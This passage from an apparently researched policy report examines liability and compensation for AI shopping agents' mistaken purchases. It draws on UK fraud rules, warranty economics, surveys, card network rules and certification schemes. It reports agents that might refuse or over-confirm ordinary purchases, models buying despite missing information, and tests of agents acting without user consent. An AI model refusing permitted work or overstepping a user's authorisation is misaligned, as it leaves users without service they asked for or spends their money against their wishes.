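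Delay is a weaker explanation for 2026. Cases rose by 25%, and about 69% were purchase scams, which victims should notice fairly quickly when nothing arrives. Frontier Economics studied scams only up to September 2025, so its findings don't show whether the early improvement lasted.

Criminals also seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, after subtracting firms' extra costs. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, even with an allowance for scams that victims haven't yet reported.

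The British results moderately support the idea that companies prevent more fraud when they have to pay for it. They also suggest that every company able to prevent fraud should directly bear a share of the loss, which would be an argument for charging model developers as well as providers. But the rule excludes disputes over the quality, delivery or terms of a purchase, which would include most complaints about a badly chosen coat or hotel. The results are therefore no evidence that liability would make an agent better at working out what its user wants.

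### Too much caution

Providers might respond to liability by making their agents less useful. An agent could refuse to buy nonrefundable tickets, avoid unfamiliar shops and ask for confirmation so often that the user gives up. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, so it wouldn't lose a fee by blocking a purchase. OpenAI could also withdraw the wallet.

British payment firms added warnings and delays, mainly to riskier payments. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that people used bank transfers less as a result. Some interviewees feared that firms would stop serving higher-risk customers, but the evaluation covers too short a period to show whether they will. The evidence is only partly reassuring about AI agents, because an AI company could drop a shopping feature far more easily than a bank could stop offering transfers.

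Competition would limit the damage, since users pay for agents that get things done and can switch providers. Some extra caution would also be welcome. Most families would want an agent to ask before spending $1,600 on nonrefundable flights. A cap on each claim would also help, because it would let a provider offer riskier purchases without unlimited liability. Britain's cap covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full, but a much lower cap could be enough for an agent that mostly buys groceries.

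### The cost of deciding claims

A right to compensation isn't worth much to a user who has to sue for it, because few people would go to court over a $400 plane ticket and almost nobody would over a coat. Rubin (1997), in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law*, argues that the enforcement mechanism in the Uniform Commercial Code severely disadvantages consumers who seek the remedies the code gives them.

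Strict liability makes claims cheaper because nobody has to prove that the provider was careless, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent made a mistake. British banks close 82% of scam claims within five business days, which suggests that a large scheme can be quick. But Frontier Economics' estimates imply that the rule added £13 million to £14 million a year in administration costs, or very roughly £45 per claim. Automatic refunds for small amounts would be cheaper, even if some users lied.

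It has been particularly hard to judge whether customers were careful enough. Banks reject only about 3% of claims on this ground, but Frontier Economics found that one firm had rejected more than a quarter, while others had rejected none. Banks also said the standard was hard to apply. These problems support Cooter and Rubin's preference for ignoring carelessness and giving the customer a small, fixed share of the loss, which is crude but known to everyone in advance.

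### Dividing the loss among several parties

The least-cost test gives a different answer for each of the five cases. The table assumes that nobody can recover the money from the thief or deceiver.

| Case | Cheapest way to prevent it | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses the agent or its credentials | Better identity checks; prompt reporting by the user | The provider, wallet or issuer, depending on whose check failed; a small share for the user, and more if they report late |
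| The agent breaks an explicit instruction | Comparing the order with the instruction before paying | The provider, or a merchant that skipped a check it had agreed to make |
| The agent misreads an ambiguous instruction | A question from the agent | Mostly the provider, with a small fixed share for the user; the user, if they answered the question wrongly |
| A third party deceives the agent | Limiting what web pages can make the agent do; keeping fake shops out of the payment system | The provider and the fake shop's acquirer, with a share for the model developer if the weakness is in the model |
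| The agent does as told and the user regrets it | More thought before ordering | The user |

The provider appears in four of the five rows, which makes provider liability an attractive rule of thumb. But the provider should bear a loss alone only when its agent breaks an explicit instruction, and even then a merchant may have contributed by skipping a check.

Losses from deception should be shared most widely. An acquirer that signs up a fake shop is much like a British firm that opens an account for a fraudster, so an even split between provider and acquirer would give both a reason to look harder for fraud. According to Business Quarter, 58% of scam cases start on online platforms, but the British rule doesn't require those platforms to reimburse anyone. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that reimbursement has helped victims but says it isn't stopping the fraud,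 and calls for tougher duties on the platforms. UK Finance's members would benefit if someone else shared the cost, but the PSR also wants technology and telecoms companies to do more. For agents, the equivalent of these platforms would be a search engine or marketplace that showed them the fake shop.

Splitting a loss can discourage worthwhile precautions. A provider that bears half of a $100 loss has no financial reason to spend $60 on preventing it. An even split therefore makes sense when several parties can each take cheap precautions, as with deception. It makes less sense when the agent breaks an instruction, because the provider can do nearly all the prevention. The user's share of the loss from an ambiguous order can also be small. Mann points out that customers still have some motive to be careful when someone else bears the whole loss, because getting the money back is a nuisance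 and they may doubt that it will come.

Applying the table to Wagman's family holiday would produce three claims. If the parents typed the right dates, the provider owes them for the flights. If they asked for a hotel "near the beach" and the agent never checked what that meant, the provider also bears most of the hotel cost. The airline should pay for the checked bags if its agent concealed the change, and the provider should pay if the change was easy to see.

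A family should not have to pursue three companies over one holiday. The provider could refund them and then collect from the others, as a British bank refunds a customer who has been defrauded and shares the cost with the receiving firm. British banks can do this because they belong to the same payment system and answer to the same regulator, but an AI provider may have no contract with the airline. *Private Disordering*, a law article on card fraud, defends the legal caps on consumers' losses and proposes that regulators coordinate card security through a body that represents everyone in the networks. A similar body for agents would need to include AI companies and settle each party's share before the family books.

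## Whether a promise of compensation is a reason to trust an agent

If the family had known before booking that the provider would refund every mistake, they might have been more willing to let the agent arrange their holiday. We might call this greater trust, but it could mean either that they believed the agent would book the right flights, or that they doubted it would and used it anyway because somebody would cover the loss.

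A promise of compensation gives people a reason to rely on an agent. If the provider is certain to refund a $400 ticket, the user risks little more than time and trouble, however bad the agent is. But the promise doesn't make the agent better at choosing flights, unless liability prompts the provider to improve it. The promise is a reason to trust the agent itself only if it is evidence of how often the agent goes wrong.

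Hua and colleagues explicitly propose that users could rely on an agent without believing it will always work correctly. They assume that no training can rule out failure, so they would give users an enforceable right to compensation.

### What users can infer from a guarantee

Economists have studied the same problem with ordinary warranties. The maker of a washing machine usually knows better than the buyer how long it will last. Michael Spence's *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) showed how a warranty can convey this knowledge to the buyer. A warranty costs more to honour on a machine that often breaks, so the makers of reliable machines can afford to offer better warranties.

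Suppose, with invented numbers, that two providers sell shopping agents that look alike. Each user makes 50 purchases a year, and a mistake costs $40 on average. The careful provider's agent gets one purchase in 100 wrong, and the careless provider's gets one in 10 wrong. The careful provider offers to refund every mistake for an extra $30 a year.

| Per user, per year | Careful provider | Careless provider |
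|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.5 | 5 |
| Refunds, if the provider pays for every mistake | $20 | $200 |
| Result of charging $30 for that guarantee | $10 gain | $170 loss |
| Refunds, if the provider pays for one mistake in ten | $2 | $20 |
| Result of charging $30 for that guarantee | $28 gain | $10 gain |

A user who can't tell the agents apart expects to lose $110 a year, halfway between $20 with the careful provider and $200 with the careless one, so $30 is a good price for full cover. The careless provider would lose $170 on every user if it made the same offer. A user who sees full cover offered for $30 can therefore infer that the provider expects few mistakes.

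*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that buyers can also learn from the absence of a warranty. Once the best provider offers a guarantee, users have reason to think worse of all the others. The next-best provider then gains by offering one too, and so on until only the worst has none. If this is right, competition could produce guarantees without a law requiring them. But the argument assumes that providers know their own error rates, that users can hold them to the promise, and that users don't cause many of the losses themselves. The last assumption is doubtful for agents, because they depend so much on what their users tell them.

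A user who is certain of a full refund has little need to infer from the promise of compensation that the agent is reliable, because its mistakes won't cost them money. The inference is useful for harms that a refund doesn't cover, such as a holiday ruined by a booking for the wrong dates, because a reliable agent will rarely cause them.

### When the inference fails

In the last two rows of the table, the provider pays for only one mistake in ten. The careless provider now makes money on the same $30 charge, so users can't infer anything from the offer.

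A provider can promise compensation but pay little of it by excluding many kinds of loss. An older eBay protection programme excluded intangible items, goods collected in person, goods lost or damaged in the post, and buyer's remorse, among other things. A similar list for agents could exclude plane tickets, hotel rooms and most errors of judgement. A difficult claims process also reduces payouts, since a user who has to find an old conversation and argue about what it meant may give up on $40. People see the word "guarantee" when they subscribe, but they usually learn about the claims process only after something has gone wrong.

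A law that made every provider pay would also remove the signal, because careful and careless providers would all make the same promise. Prices might still help users tell them apart, since in the example the careless provider's costs would rise by $180 more than the careful provider's. But users would have to pick that difference out of a subscription price that also covers many other things. A provider could still distinguish itself by promising more than the law required.

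A rich company can offer a guarantee that loses money. With a million users, the careless provider would lose $170 million a year, which a large AI company might accept for a while to take customers from the careful one. A start-up that would go bankrupt after a few big claims can promise any amount of compensation. When a different company makes the promise, as American Express has for agents registered on its network, users mainly learn how carefully that company admits agents.

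Tests provide more direct evidence of how agents behave. Wajo AI's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world of businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines, with traps to test whether assistants would do things the user hadn't agreed to. The company's own assistant, Fo, avoided this in 94% of the trap runs, compared with 74% for OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. Wajo AI designed the test that its own product won, so an independent version would be stronger evidence. Even so, users can learn more about whether an agent will overstep from a result like this than from a refund policy.

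### What shoppers say

Surveys on letting agents buy things produce very different answers, and most of them come from companies with something to sell. Riskified, which sells merchants protection against chargebacks, produced its *Global Study* and a later survey (Riskified, 2026). A Visa company commissioned PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026). ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a survey by Croud, a marketing agency. Gartner (2026) and Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* come from research firms that advise businesses.

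| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskified, autumn 2025 | 5,400 recent online shoppers in nine countries | Comfort with an agent making purchases | 70% at least somewhat comfortable |
| Gartner, January 2026 | 322 US consumers | Willingness to let AI make purchase decisions | 11% at most, even for things like household supplies |
| Riskified, early 2026 | 2,000 recent online shoppers in the US and UK | Comfort with an agent making purchases | 55% not comfortable |
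| PYMNTS Intelligence, March 2026 | 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the UAE | Willingness to give an agent full autonomy | 6% |
| PYMNTS Intelligence, March 2026 | The same | Willingness to let an agent order by itself under the right conditions | 61% |
| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada | Comfort with an agent paying by itself within preset limits | About 75% uncomfortable |
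| Croud, in ConsumerAffairs, August 2026 | Americans | Willingness to let AI buy something without approving that purchase | 69% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the spread. PYMNTS Intelligence got both 6% and 61% from the same people, because many would let an agent buy something under some condition but very few would let it buy without restrictions.

Riskified presents its two results as a sign of growing unease, but the first survey covered nine countries and the second only two. Attitudes differ a lot between countries. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 31% of Americans said no condition would make them comfortable with an autonomous agent, compared with 9% of people in the UAE.

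Compensation is one of several things that people want. When PYMNTS Intelligence offered a list of conditions, 40% chose human support if something went wrong, 37% chose approving each purchase, 33% chose easy cancellation, reversal or dispute, and 28% chose clear liability for mistakes. The list didn't include a refund from the agent's provider, and someone could choose clear liability just to know whom to call. In an Accenture survey that Chain Store Age describes, 31% said that a successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, but only alongside protections such as clear recourse. They seem to want both evidence that the agent works and a remedy if it doesn't.

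People also limit how much they could lose. YouGov found that 81% of likely adopters would be uncomfortable letting an agent spend more than $100 without authorisation, and 48% wouldn't let it spend more than $25. A believable guarantee might raise those limits.

Many shoppers already think the AI company should pay. In Riskified's 2026 survey, 50.8% would hold the AI platform responsible for unauthorised or mistaken purchases, 23.2% the retailer and 18.7% themselves. Forrester found the same expectation, but people weren't confident that anyone would protect them. A binding promise of compensation could give them that confidence.

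The largest effect in any of these surveys appears in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, by Visa's product chief (Forestell, 2026). It reports that 23% of Americans trust generative AI to handle payments for them, but that 61% do when Visa secures the transaction. The Harris Poll surveyed about 1,030 people about each brand. The comparison changes the company behind the payment without mentioning refunds, so respondents may have been thinking of Visa's fraud checks, its dispute process or just its familiar name.

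### Experiments and marketplaces

No published experiment seems to have varied whether an agent's provider promises refunds and measured how much people let the agent buy. The nearest is *Preference Is Not Permission*, in which Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to imagine themselves as particular shoppers and hotel guests and decide in each case whether the agent should buy, ask first or leave the item alone. They varied details of each case, such as the price, the product information and whether the buyer could return the item.

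The limits people set shifted sharply with each of these factors, so being able to undo a purchase does seem to matter. But the study had only 15 participants, who spent imaginary money, so it is weak evidence of what millions of people would do with their own. Returning a coat to a shop also isn't the same as claiming its price from an AI company. More worryingly, the AI models often went ahead with a purchase even after reporting that important product information was missing.

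*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an experiment with real payments in which consumers had either a big or a small problem and didn't know which. They could go to an expert, human or AI, who would diagnose and treat it, or stay out of the market and take a small certain payment. Without a liability rule, experts could sell a cheap treatment that wouldn't fix a big problem, and consumers were generally less willing to go to an AI expert than to a human one. The liability rule obliged the expert to solve the problem, so it resembles a safeguard that always works more than a refund after a failure.

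Evidence on refunds comes from eBay, which added buyer protection to a system that already gave badges to reputable sellers. In *Reputation and Regulations*, Hui and colleagues (2016) found that the premium sellers with a badge could charge shrank once buyers had protection, presumably because buying from a seller without a badge had become less risky. Sellers who stayed provided better quality, and poor ones left faster. Hui and colleagues estimate that the protection raised total welfare, the combined benefit to buyers and sellers, by 2.9%.

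*More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found the opposite at Eachnet, a Chinese marketplace. In October 2001 Eachnet began reimbursing cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98% of completed sales in full. Eleven months later it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100 yuan. Purchases of different sizes therefore lost different amounts of protection, which let the researchers separate the policy's effect from the site's rapid growth. More generous protection went with less positive feedback for sellers, more official warnings to them and fewer completed sales.

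Cai and colleagues explain this with a model in which protected buyers are willing to pay more, and the higher prices attract dishonest sellers. Some of the extra warnings may have come from buyers complaining more because a complaint could bring them money. That wouldn't explain the poorer feedback as easily, because Eachnet collected feedback separately from claims.

The results on the two marketplaces probably differed partly because of who ended up paying. Eachnet paid the claims itself and did not fine cheating sellers, though it banned them after three warnings. eBay normally recovers refunds from the seller. If this explains the difference, a promise of compensation will improve agents when the company that controls their quality bears the cost. A provider that pays for its own agent's mistakes meets this condition. A bank that covers agents built by others might attract worse ones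 unless it charges their providers or removes the bad agents.

A promise may also do little if buyers don't believe it. In a 2011 study described by Cai and colleagues, Roberts found that buyer protection on a US website for tractors and farm machinery did not take the place of a good reputation. Roberts thought that buyers might have been sceptical of the scheme or indifferent to small differences in reputation. *How much do online consumers really value free product returns?*, another study of eBay, found that buyers valued even full refunds less than one might expect, and that a non-refundable shipping charge quickly wiped out the benefit. Similarly, an agent's user who gets back $74 for a coat but has to pay the postage may not feel compensated.

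### What money does not restore

Time is the most common loss that refunds don't cover. Gartner also surveyed 846 Americans in late 2025, and 62% of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said that information from it had wasted their time. A provider could add a fixed sum for the trouble of a failed purchase, but claiming it would also take time.

Some purchases have to be right on a particular date. If the child's coat arrives in the wrong size the night before a school trip, a refund won't get them the right size in time. The family could get back all $5,000 for their holiday and still have used up a week of school holidays and time off work.

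Privacy losses are even harder to compensate. When an agent gives a passport number and home address to a fake hotel site, the provider can refund the booking, but nobody can undo the disclosure. In Riskified's 2025 survey, 26% of shoppers named privacy as their main worry about agents, compared with 18% who named mistakes. A guarantee could even increase this risk if people take a promise about money as a general assurance and also connect the agent to their email and documents.

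Some losses are too large or too uncertain for anyone to promise to repay. Hua and colleagues point out that users may have to give agents access to passwords, data or a company's software before they can check the work, which makes the possible loss hard to bound in advance. They expect sensible users to give such agents only low-stakes tasks, and their scheme deals only with monetary losses. Even when the size of a loss is known, repayment may not make up for it. If an agent sends a $60,000 house deposit to a fraudster and the provider repays it six months later, someone else may already have bought the house.

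## Ways of making providers pay: rules, guarantees and bonds

Users can count on a refund for an agent's mistake only if someone has a duty to pay it. A statute or a card network's rules could impose that duty on the provider. A company could also bind itself with a promise, although the best-known promise about agents' purchases comes from American Express, not an AI company. Finally, a certification scheme could require providers to buy insurance or set money aside before their agents may use customers' accounts.

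To compare these routes, suppose a user tells an agent to buy a Friday plane ticket for no more than $450. The agent buys a nonrefundable Saturday ticket for $400. The user notices two days later, after the airline's free cancellation period has ended. The agent plainly broke an instruction, so any route worth having should get the user the $400 back.

### Laws that would require a refund

Lawmakers could extend banks' existing duty to investigate errors. When a customer reports an error under Regulation E, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or at least 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. In March 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB to update the regulation so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026).

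If the CFPB counted the Saturday ticket as an error, a user who paid by debit card would get the $400 back from the bank. The bank would want to recover it from the provider. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, advises banks to put indemnities in their contracts with AI companies. But a bank often has no contract with the company whose agent used its customer's card. The law would therefore have to give the bank a claim against the provider, or make the provider refund the user directly.

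The New York enforcement attorney whose remarks PYMNTS reported in November wanted the provider to bear these losses. The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, which have good reason to like the idea. Banks' own public statements have been vaguer. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records an exchange between Congressman Bill Foster and Paige Pidano Paridon of the institute, which lobbies for large banks. She said Congress and regulators should "carefully consider" what happens when an agent makes an unauthorised payment, but didn't say who should pay. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's merchant services, told Payments Dive that the rules on agents that buy the wrong thing are "not fully formed yet".

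The Trump administration favors liability over new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, want existing law to hold developers financially responsible for the safety of their products. They are concerned with security breaches and other serious harm more than mistaken purchases such as plane tickets. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, but he also warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

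Existing law can make a company pay for its software's errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger in that case had an easier claim than the user with the Saturday ticket, because the chatbot had misdescribed the airline's own refund policy. An AI provider does not sell the ticket, and its terms may limit what it owes.

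Congress is drafting bills on AI liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, so a product liability statute would help with an unintended purchase only if it clearly covered such losses.

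Another bill, the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act of 2024, would have made American banks refund customers whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money. The National Consumer Law Center and other consumer groups supported it, but it didn't pass. It might have covered an agent that paid a fake shop, but not the agent that booked Saturday, because no fraudster was involved.

In August 2025 the CFPB asked whether companies that access customers' financial data on their behalf should owe them a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the customers' interests first. Such a duty might help a user whose agent favoured a shop that paid for placement. FBT Gibbons points out that it wouldn't settle who bears the loss when an agent stays within its settings but does something the user never expected.

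### Proposals in Europe

The EU has gone further than the United States in writing rules for shopping agents, but so far its rules govern how an agent gets permission. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, includes an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Chargeflow, the article has two main requirements. Consumers would choose, when they first use an agent, whether it must ask before every purchase, before some purchases (such as those above a certain price) or never. If the provider is paid for proposing a purchase, it would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's approval, whatever the setting.

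The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. A fine would give providers a strong reason to respect the settings, but it wouldn't reimburse anyone. The rule on permission might not help the user with the Saturday ticket, because an agent set to buy without asking could violate an instruction and still comply with the rule.

Users might still be able to claim compensation. EU consumers can already seek compensation for harm from unfair commercial practices, and the proposal would replace the directive that gives them this right but keep its substance. If the final text extends the right to the new duties on agents, a user whose agent ignored a "confirm every purchase" setting could have a claim. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions.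 The rules would apply only 12 months after they enter into force.

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, urged the EU to do more. It warned that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss from a wrong purchase between consumer, provider and trader, which gives consumers little reason to delegate purchases and providers little incentive to offer the service.

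Britain's Treasury has asked more directly whether the rules on consent, identity checks and who pays should change for agent payments. Its consultation closed on 6 October, and by mid-November the Treasury hadn't published its response.

### A network rule that shifts the loss

A card network could act faster than a legislature. It could charge providers for losses when they haven't registered or can't prove what the user asked for, much as the networks once charged shops that had no chip reader. Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that "No liability shift exists yet". Suresh wants any future rule to protect merchants from carrying too much of the loss.

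Visa's current rules, as quoted by TinyFish, hold the cardholder responsible for what the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". An agent platform may use only the criteria the cardholder set, and Visa can disqualify a platform. In the Saturday ticket example, the provider would have broken Visa's rules by ignoring the user's criteria and could lose its place in the programme. The user would still owe the $400 unless the law or another dispute rule protected them. Mastercard's public rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons' analysis from the spring.

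A network can enforce its rules only against companies that have agreed to them, directly or through a member bank. An unregistered provider hasn't, so the network couldn't make it pay. The loss would fall on whichever bank or merchant let the payment through. Holding them liable might still be useful, because they would then turn unregistered agents away.

Proof of intent works better as a trigger if the network words the rule carefully. A shop with a chip reader had done what the network wanted, but a provider that can produce the user's instruction has only kept good records. If the rule charged providers only for missing records, the company behind the Saturday ticket could show that the user had asked for Friday and still owe nothing. The rule would have to treat an order that contradicts the record the same way as an order with no record.

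Such a rule would also apply only to cards. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins. Payments settle at once, and nobody has a right to reverse them. If Visa made providers pay for mistakes on its cards, some providers might steer purchases to stablecoins to avoid the cost. A statute could prevent this by covering every means of payment.

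Any shift will probably first require a common way to label agents' payments. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for agents on 1 September and may next work on markers that identify orders placed by agents. Banks could use those markers to see which disputes a new rule covered, but the networks would still have to decide who pays.

### American Express's promise

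American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026, together with a set of tools for companies that build agents. It is the most concrete promise in this field, and it uses a written trigger. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
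- The agent has sent American Express the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of the request that the customer approved.
- The purchase deviates from that record.
- The customer has first started a return with the merchant, where a return is possible.

If a claim succeeds, the customer gets the full price plus other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. That could include the postage for returning a coat, which many refund schemes leave out. American Express reviews each claim and may refuse it if the request was subjective or impossible to verify. Its examples of such wording are "best" and "really nice". Customers keep their ordinary right to dispute the charge.

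The Saturday ticket qualifies if the agent recorded that the user wanted a Friday flight. The user would first ask the airline for a refund, and if it refused, American Express would pay $400. If the agent had recorded only "one flight to Denver, up to $450", the ticket would match the record, and the claim would probably fail even though the user had typed "Friday". The provider's software would have left out the day, although the user could have noticed this when approving the record.

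Wagman's family would be less well protected. American Express might pay for flights booked on the wrong dates, but a request for a hotel "near the beach" could easily count as subjective. The promise therefore covers an agent's failure to follow instructions much better than its poor judgement, as one would expect from a company that has to settle claims cheaply.

The protection did not take effect when it was announced. Under its May 2026 terms, American Express would still only protect customers "in the future", and the list of registered agents was "coming soon". American Express had released some of its developer specifications in April, but not the one for registering agents. American Express can also change the terms or suspend agents' purchases at any time. OpenAI is among the named supporters, but its agents may not be registered. A ChatGPT Wallet user with an American Express card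 would need to check that the protection had started and that it covered dots.

### Who repays American Express

Under these terms American Express pays, and the AI provider may lose nothing. The terms don't state whether American Express will try to recover the money, but it could try three sources.

It could take the money from the merchant through an ordinary card dispute. Suresh notes that the promise protects the cardholder but doesn't settle how much of the loss the merchant bears. Charging the airline would be hard to defend, since it sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered.

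American Express could require providers to sign an indemnity when they register. This would be the best arrangement for safety, because the company that can improve the agent would pay for the agent's errors. Whether American Express can get such a term depends on its bargaining power. A start-up that needs access to American Express cardholders would probably sign, but OpenAI might not.

Otherwise, American Express could try to take over the user's claim against the provider, as insurers often do after paying a customer. This is called subrogation, and it generally gives the company no better rights than the customer had. Under a cap like the one in OpenAI's 2025 terms, a user paying $20 a month could pass on a claim worth at most $240, which would leave American Express $160 short on the ticket before legal fees.

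Luke Gebb, the company's head of global innovation, justified accepting the cost by saying that agents will improve and that confident customers will make more purchases on the network (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). This could work if errors are rare. If American Express kept, hypothetically, $2 of every $100 spent after its other costs, it would need $20,000 of extra purchases to pay for one $400 ticket.

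### What copyright indemnities show

AI companies have already promised to pay for one kind of mistake. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each offered to protect certain business customers against claims that their AI's output infringed copyright. Microsoft, for example, promised to defend customers in court and pay any judgment or settlement, as long as they had used the product's built-in filters.

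These promises resemble a guarantee for agents in some ways. In both cases, the AI company knows more about the risk than the customer does and can reduce it by changing the product, and worried customers might not buy without protection. A guarantee for agents could also have a condition like the one about filters, covering only users who left the agent's spending controls on.

But it is much easier for an AI company to promise to pay copyright claims than claims over unintended purchases. Copyright claims come from outsiders who have to persuade a court, so the company doesn't need to decide whether its own customer is telling the truth. They are also rare, and many raise the same legal question, which the company would want to fight anyway to protect its business. A guarantee for purchases would bring a stream of small claims from the company's own users, each about a different purchase.

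A large company can refuse to buy software without an indemnity, while a subscriber paying $20 a month has to accept the standard terms. OpenAI's copyright promise covered ChatGPT Enterprise and its service for developers, but not ordinary subscribers. Guarantees for agent purchases may therefore appear first in contracts with businesses that use agents to order supplies.

None of these indemnities would pay for the Saturday ticket, since no outsider is suing the user.

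### Certification with insurance or a bond

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu propose a bargain between agent providers and the websites where their agents shop. A certified agent would get protected access to a user's account, and the website couldn't refuse it merely for being automated. In return, the provider would accept responsibility when the agent acted outside its authority. Because Amazon and United Airlines refuse to let agents buy, certified access would be valuable to providers, and they would risk losing it if they broke their promises.

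Zhang and Xu divide responsibility among four parties. The table applies their division to the ticket.

| Party | Responsible for | The Saturday ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Acting outside the user's authorisation, unsafe automation under its control, missing records, ignoring a withdrawn permission | Pays the $400 |
| Platform where the agent acts | Shutting out certified agents without good reason, negligent basic security | Owes nothing |
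| User | Fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding a required warning | Bears the loss only after overriding a warning that the flight left on Saturday |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, failing to update standards after a known risk | Might share the loss if it had certified an agent that it should have known misread dates |

The division is close to what the least-cost avoider test would give, but Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't prove this liability rule is best. In their simulations, conditional certification did better than full control by either the platform or the user in 13 of 14 versions of the model. But the simulations compare access rules and don't test whether providers would pay refunds.

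The table also doesn't cover a certified agent that stays within its authority but chooses badly. If such an agent booked a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, the family could have no one to claim against.

Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification, so that there is money to pay claims. A bond here is money, or a financial company's promise of money, that claimants can draw on if the provider doesn't pay. Similarly, EU law already requires package holiday organisers to hold security that refunds travellers if the organiser goes bankrupt.

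Zhang and Xu give no amounts, but the size of a bond determines how much users could recover. A $1 million bond would cover 2,500 tickets at $400 each. If a faulty update made agents book 100,000 wrong tickets and the provider went bankrupt, the same bond would pay $10 per ticket. A regulator could tie the bond to how much the provider's agents are allowed to spend, so that it grew with the possible losses.

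Zhang and Xu consider who should certify agents under the scheme. Platforms could do it, but a shopping site could use safety rules to keep out competitors to its own assistant. Government certification avoids that conflict but may be too slow for software that changes every month. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public supervision, at least where a platform competes with the agents or certification affects a whole market.

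A bond also works only if it is clear whose agent made the purchase. Blycha and colleagues want a public registry that ties each agent to a person or company. They argue that strict liability without such a system would be hard to manage or insure, and could discourage companies from using agents. Arbel and colleagues would go further and create "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that humans own and AIs run. These could hold property and be sued in their own names. The user with the Saturday ticket would then know whom to sue, but could recover the $400 only if the corporation had it, so the corporation too would need a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

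### The $400 ticket under each route

The table assumes that each route works as its supporters would like, except in the row on progress.

| | Refund duty in law | Network rule on proof of intent | American Express's promise | Certification with a bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A wrong purchase that the law defines as an error | The provider has no record of the instruction, or the order contradicts it | The purchase deviates from the approved record | The agent acts outside its authority |
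| Who pays the user | The bank or the provider, depending on the law | The card issuer, which collects from the provider through the network | American Express | The provider, or its insurer or bond if it can't |
| Limit | Whatever the law sets | Probably the purchase price | The price and reasonable direct charges | The provider's funds plus the insurance or bond |
| Who decides disputes | The bank or provider first, then a regulator or court | The banks, then the network | American Express | A fast dispute process that the scheme would have to design |
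| Progress by late 2026 | Requests, draft bills and consultations | No such rule; Visa holds the cardholder responsible | Announced in April, not yet in force in May | An academic proposal |
| The Saturday ticket | $400 back, if the law covers broken instructions | $400 back on a card, nothing on a stablecoin payment | $400 back, if the agent is registered and the record includes "Friday" | $400 back, if the bond is large enough |

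American Express offers the simplest claim for the user, who already has an account with the company and knows how to dispute a charge, but the provider might never bear the cost. Certification ties up the provider's own money but leaves the user to claim from an unfamiliar scheme. The two could be combined to address both weaknesses, with the card company refunding the $400 within days and then collecting it from the provider's bond. If a provider's agents kept booking the wrong day, its bond would shrink until the provider had to top it up or lose its certificate.

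## The Agentic Risk Standard: escrow, collateral and underwriting

A rule that providers must set money aside does not settle how much they should lock up for each purchase or who may release it. The most detailed published answer is the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS). Researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and the companies Virtuals Protocol and t54 Labs published it on 8 April 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). ARS specifies which messages the parties must sign, and in what order, before any money moves. It applies after a scheme such as AP2 or Verifiable Intent has confirmed that the agent may act.

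### Why escrow isn't enough

If an agent writes a report for a fee, the user risks only the fee, which escrow can protect. A third party holds the fee, then pays it to the agent's company if the work passes or returns it to the user if it doesn't.

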